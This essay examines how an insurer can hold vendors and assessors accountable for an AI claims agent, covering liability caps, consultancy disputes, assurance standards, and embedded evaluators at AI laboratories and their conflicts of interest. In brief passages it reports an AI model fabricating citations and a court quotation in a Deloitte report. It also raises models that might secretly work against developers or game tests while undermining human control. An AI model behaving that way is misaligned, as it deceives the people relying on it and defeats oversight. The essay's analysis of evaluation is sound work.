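Liability caps matter even more for rare, large faults. If 4,000 bad claims after a storm cost A$1 million and the provider's liability is capped at a year's fees, A$438,000, the insurer would bear at least A$562,000. The provider saves nothing when a daily spending limit or a quick way to stop the agent reduces losses above the cap.

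Providers have good reasons to insist on liability caps. At A$1 a claim, a provider that covered every loss and did no review would pay out its whole fee, and one bad week could bankrupt a small integrator. Providers also can't control everything that goes wrong, since the insurer may leave an outdated policy where the agent can find it, or the laboratory may replace the model. They would charge more to accept more liability, so the insurer may reasonably prefer a cheap contract with a low cap, provided it then pays for the controls itself.

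The insurer may also have separate contracts with the integrator, the software vendor and the laboratory, each with its own liability cap and exclusions. After a bad payment, the integrator could blame the model, and the laboratory could point to its warning that customers must check the output. The insurer would need logs that show whose part of the system failed, so the choice of what to log also affects whether it can recover any money.

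Some vendors accept the loss from a mistake. Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, guarantees the orders it approves against chargebacks, the payments a shop must return when a cardholder disputes a purchase. Bain describes Riskified's fee as a percentage of approved orders, so the company has a reason to approve good orders as well as to reject fraudulent ones. A claims contract would need the same balance, because a provider liable for bad payments but not for wrongful refusals could protect itself by refusing too many claims.

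### Three disputes

Marin County in California hired Deloitte to install SAP's software and sued the firm in 2010 for about $30 million, alleging fraud and misrepresentation as well as breach of contract. The county said Deloitte had promised experts but used the project to train inexperienced staff. Deloitte denied this and said it had met its obligations, and the two sides eventually settled. Fraud is harder to prove than breach of contract, but courts often refuse to let a company use a liability cap to limit what it owes for its own fraud. A client that signs a low cap may therefore have to accuse its adviser of dishonesty to recover most of a large loss.

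The car rental company Hertz sued Accenture in 2019 over a new website and mobile apps that Hertz said never worked properly. It wanted back more than $32 million in fees, plus the cost of repairing the work. Hertz also alleged that Accenture had skipped some tests and that others were so inadequate they were misleading. Accenture said the claims had no merit. These are one side's allegations, but our insurer faces the same risk if the firm that builds its agent is the only one that tests it. Hertz said it had hired Accenture because it lacked the expertise to do the project itself, so it would presumably have struggled to check the tests too.

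The third dispute involved AI directly and never reached a court. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report to the government's employment department. The report, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The department said the report's main findings and recommendations still stood.

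A partial refund is a small penalty for a firm of Deloitte's size, and it is unrelated to the harm the errors might have done. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication, so they had passed through whatever review Deloitte and the department carried out. They were unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a reference. A client would find it much harder to show that a recommended payment limit was A$2,000 too high.

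None of these disputes is about an AI agent that acted on its own. They are also a poor guide to how often advisers fail, since most unhappy clients probably settle privately or hire someone else.

### Reputation and repeat business

Advisers may look after their clients' interests even when their contracts don't require it, because they want to be hired again. In our example, dropping the review saves the provider A$175,200 a year. Suppose the provider makes a profit of A$87,600 a year from the contract and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of A$438,000. It would lose by dropping the review only if this raised the chance of losing the contract by more than 40 percentage points. But suppose it has 20 such clients who would all leave if they heard what had happened. It then has A$8.76 million at stake, and would lose by dropping the review if this raised the chance of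 losing those clients by more than 2 percentage points.

Other clients did hear about Deloitte's refund in Australia. The news spread around the world, and the embarrassment may well have hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. Large consultancies have far more future business to lose than small integrators, so concern for their reputation should constrain them more.

Clients do seem to react to disappointing work. In a Source Global survey of technology consulting clients, reported by The Irish Times, only one in three considered an IT transformation project wholly successful, and 55% expected to use the Big Four more over the next 12 months, down from 80% a year earlier. Some of that fall may reflect AI tools that let companies do the work themselves. Meyers said it had "never been easier" to take work in-house, and Commerzbank's head of AI, Oliver Dörler, said that consultants often learned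 more from the bank than the bank did from them.

More than half of the clients planned to buy more from these firms, although few called their projects wholly successful. That is a demanding standard, and a company may reasonably return to an adviser that did a decent job. But repeat business can also reward the wrong behaviour. Meyers complained that consultancies encourage their partners to sell more to each client every year, and Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed firms to change the teams that serve it. A partner who is expected to increase sales may hesitate to tell a claims director that the agent isn't ready, especially if the director has already promised the savings to the board.

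An adviser's concern for its reputation protects clients best against failures that happen soon and in public, but a weak control may not fail for years, and the failure may stay private. If the insurer drops its review and nothing serious goes wrong for five years, the adviser will have a satisfied client and a good reference. If something does go wrong, a confidentiality clause may keep the adviser's other clients from hearing about it. The insurer could ask for the right to describe any serious failure to other insurers and to its regulator, which might deter a large provider more than a slightly higher liability cap would.

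## When the adviser also assesses the system

An insurer that doesn't want to rely on an adviser's concern for its own reputation can pay an outside party to examine the agent and report on it. The large audit firms, the best-known providers of such examinations, also advise on AI agents and install them. Since September, a consultancy that sells Anthropic's AI model has also had the job of evaluating it.

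### What an assurance engagement involves

Assurance is an assessment by an outside party that a system or organization meets stated criteria. Accountants use the international standard ISAE 3000 for assurance on subjects other than past company accounts, such as carbon emissions or computer controls. The table applies the main elements to our insurer's claims agent.

| Element | A useful version | A weak version |
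|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A handler opens the documents and approves every payment | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Access | The live system, its logs, past claims and the handlers | A demonstration and a folder of policies |
| Tests | Planted false claims, attempts to exceed the payment limit, a drill in stopping the agent | Interviews with managers |
| Report | A written conclusion that lists the failures | A presentation with recommendations |
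| Readers | The board, and the regulator if it asks | The manager who ordered the work |

The choice of criteria limits what anyone can learn from the rest of the assessment. If the insurer lets its agent pay up to A$5,000 without approval, an assessor can confirm that the limit is enforced, but the board can't conclude from a clean report that A$5,000 is a sensible limit.

Assessors also offer different levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance means they collect enough evidence to state that the system meets the criteria. Limited assurance means they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the system fails the criteria. Some reports cover the design of controls on a single date, while others cover how the controls worked over several months. An approval step that handlers skip on busy days could pass a check of its design but fail a test of how it worked over six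 months.

Even the longer test may be less thorough than a board imagines. For a control that staff perform many times a day, auditors commonly examine 25 to 60 cases. If handlers properly approved all 60 payments in a random sample, the insurer can be about 95% confident that they skip fewer than 5% of approvals. At 1,200 payments a day, nearly 60 could still go unapproved daily. Such a sample can show that handlers generally follow a rule, but it is far too small to show that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

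Assessors often restrict a report to the client and a few named readers, partly to limit who can sue them. An insurer buying an AI agent may therefore see only the vendor's certificate or summary until it signs a confidentiality agreement.

### Audit firms and the ISO certificate

PwC's British firm launched a service called Assurance for AI in June 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that PwC's rivals were developing similar services. An EY executive, however, told the newspaper that full assurance of AI products was still some way off because the firm could be liable if a product failed. That caution is a good sign, since a firm that could lose money over its conclusion has a reason to test it properly.

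The same firms sell readiness reviews, in which they compare a client's controls with a standard and recommend improvements. An insurer can learn a lot from a review, but the review is still advice. Management sets the scope, and the firm gives no formal opinion for anyone else to rely on. A director who hears that "one of the Big Four has looked at it" should ask which service the company bought.

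Audit firms may also have a stake in the product they assess. Deloitte and PwC belong to Anthropic's network of partners that deploy Claude, and Anthropic says it invests in "programs, funding, and teams" to support them. An insurer that wants either firm to assess a claims agent built on Claude should ask what the firm receives from the network.

Many companies seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to manage its AI. An annex lists 38 controls, such as those on data quality and event logs, and a company has to justify leaving any out. A certification body checks documents, interviews staff and samples records. It normally issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a smaller check.

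The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. Suppose our insurer decides to accept errors in 1% of payments, measures the rate weekly and investigates when it rises. It could well earn the certificate while making 12 bad payments a day. An insurer that has never measured its error rate should fail, even if its agent is more accurate. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for noticing problems, but weak evidence of how the agent will handle a forged receipt. A vendor can also replace the underlying model several times between annual visits.

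Buyers should also read the scope of a certificate, because it may cover only one product or department. Anthropic, which announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, has since concluded that outsiders need to see far more than a management system.

### Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, according to the pledge as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

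The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture bought this year, will do the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, test the safeguards against misuse, and assess alignment, or whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to staff.

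Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the total of these expected investments, not the price of the evaluation. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

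Access is the best-developed part of the arrangement, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, since training may simply have taught it to do well on the usual tests. Financial auditors can check a company's figures against accounting rules, but Faculty's staff will have to work out what to assess and by what criteria.

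### Accenture's interest in the result

Accenture also has a large business installing Claude for its clients. It advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming agent, according to Stanciuc. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards often failed, Accenture's sales staff would have to explain the finding to customers.

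The evaluation money is the smaller part of this conflict. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of it, that would be about 0.3% of the firm's revenue. Accenture's advanced AI work was bringing in about $4.4 billion a year in late 2025. If a quarter of that depended on Claude, an assumption made only for illustration, Accenture would have $1.1 billion a year at stake, more than five times the evaluation money.

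On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no "other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they assess. It doesn't mention Accenture, but Accenture doesn't meet the last condition.

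Anthropic uses a more lenient test. It writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture can argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, no matter how many Claude projects it sells. But that argument is weaker for Faculty, the small part of Accenture that does the evaluating, because this contract could be a large part of its work.

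There is still a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. Evaluating several laboratories continuously would take far more people than the specialist nonprofits have. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and someone who has watched claims handlers rush through approvals may think of tests that a laboratory researcher wouldn't. Accenture also sells rival models, so if it lost some Claude projects, it could replace them with work on those models. This reduces the conflict of interest that comes from depending on Anthropic for business, but it creates another, because Accenture's evaluators may see Anthropic's unreleased models while their colleagues install OpenAI's.

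The specialists have conflicts of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to step aside. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's members share funders and board members, and that some of their staff come from AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a charitable movement that funds much AI safety research.

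These ties could make a report less critical, but METR, unlike Accenture, doesn't earn more when another insurer has Claude handle its claims.

By 15 October, Anthropic was also working with the evaluators METR and SecureBio and was in early talks with several others. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

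METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

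Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. If Accenture works under similar terms, its commercial interests will matter more because readers won't be able to check its reasoning. Accenture does not appear to have published an assessment yet.

### Auditors after Enron

Governments faced a similar conflict of interest after Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001, having hidden debts and inflated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other services to Enron. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but had broken away before the scandal.)

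The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed American companies from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit, and designing or installing financial information systems. The client's audit committee must approve other services, such as tax advice, in advance. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. The Act also set up a board to inspect auditors, funded mostly by a levy on listed companies, but each company still pays its own auditor.

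A similar rule for AI would stop the integrator that installed our insurer's claims agent from also giving an opinion on it. Accountants already have professional rules against reviewing their own work in any assurance engagement, but those rules don't cover a consultancy such as Accenture, which isn't an accounting firm.

Researchers have found little consistent evidence that advisory fees weaken audits. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found warning signs at companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors. These companies were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts, and they made larger accounting adjustments that their business didn't explain. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) showed that these results depended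 heavily on how researchers measured fees and adjustments.

Other researchers looked at decisions and mistakes that are easier to observe. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied companies in financial distress, whose managers usually don't want the auditor to warn that the business may fail. Auditors that earned more from other services were no less likely to give the warning. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. Fees for designing financial systems, a service the Act had by then banned, were not consistently associated with more corrections. Companies that paid their auditors for tax services made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors knew the business better.

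The results support Accenture's defenders to some extent, since an adviser may understand a system better than a stranger. But auditors could lose lawsuits and their licences over a bad opinion. They also had detailed rules to apply, and a false figure in the accounts often comes to light eventually. Evaluators of AI models work without most of these constraints, so a conflict of interest could do more damage. The studies also measure averages across many companies, which would barely change if a rule prevented one Enron every ten years.

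### PwC and the Robodebt report

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran from 2015 to 2019. Its software used fixed rules, not AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if the person didn't supply payslips, spread it evenly over every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. The software would spread that income evenly over the year, counting A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. It would then calculate that the student had been overpaid and issue a demand for repayment.

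In early 2017, after many complaints, Australia's Department of Human Services hired PwC to review the Robodebt scheme for close to A$1 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that PwC had drafted a report but never delivered a final one, although the department had paid for the work. The scheme continued for more than two years, until the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful.

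A final report might not have stopped the scheme, because PwC was mainly looking at how the scheme operated, and the central problem was that it had no legal basis. A law firm later raised that problem with another department, Social Services, and its advice also stayed in draft. But a finished report is harder to ignore than a draft, because auditors and members of parliament can ask for it and officials may have to explain why they didn't act on it.

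PwC also had little commercial reason to insist on delivering a report its client didn't want. This conflict was different from Andersen's, since there is no evidence that PwC changed its findings to protect other sales. The client had too much control over whether PwC delivered a report at all. Our insurer could avoid this by having the assessor report to the board, fixing a date for the final version, and requiring a written explanation if the work stops early.

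### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best evidence concerns who pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

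The researchers tested these changes together, so nobody knows how much the central fund achieved by itself. The rechecks probably mattered a good deal, and they are harder to copy. A second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure a model's alignment. Rechecking would be easier for insurers, because a second assessor could run the same false claims through an agent. An insurers' association could collect a levy, assign assessors at random and repeat some of their tests.

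Public funding wouldn't give an assessor any authority. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A laboratory that could end an evaluation after a bad result would keep much of its influence over the evaluator, whoever funded the work.

Evidence on rotation is less encouraging. Italy made listed companies change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors need time to learn a company's business, and new evaluators would probably need at least as long to learn how a laboratory trains its models. In its letter, the Forum proposes using several evaluators at once and letting them publish their disagreements. This would keep some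 of the benefit of a fresh view without losing the evaluators' experience.

Publication helps only if the company can't easily avoid it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them, so those without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking it, but their job applicants still had no audit to consult.

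The terms for evaluators at the laboratories are more specific. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four specialist organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports on whether models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

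Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but criticizes OpenAI for giving less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Even so, a right to disclose redactions and refusals is valuable, and an insurer could copy it at no cost. If a vendor won't let an assessor see an agent's test results, the assessor should say so in the report.

Audit research gives mixed support for banning assessors from selling other services to the companies they assess. A ban would also shrink the small pool of qualified evaluators. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, for example, could not evaluate Claude while they install it. Companies could still influence evaluators in other ways. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the Forum's standard for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and for not addressing evaluators' fear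 of losing access next time. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organizations it later chose.

For our insurer, a narrower ban would be a small burden. It could refuse to let the firm that built its claims agent assess the agent, and hire one of several others. It could also bar the assessor from bidding for work on the agent for two years, so that the assessor doesn't go easy on managers it hopes to have as clients, or exaggerate faults it wants to be paid to fix.
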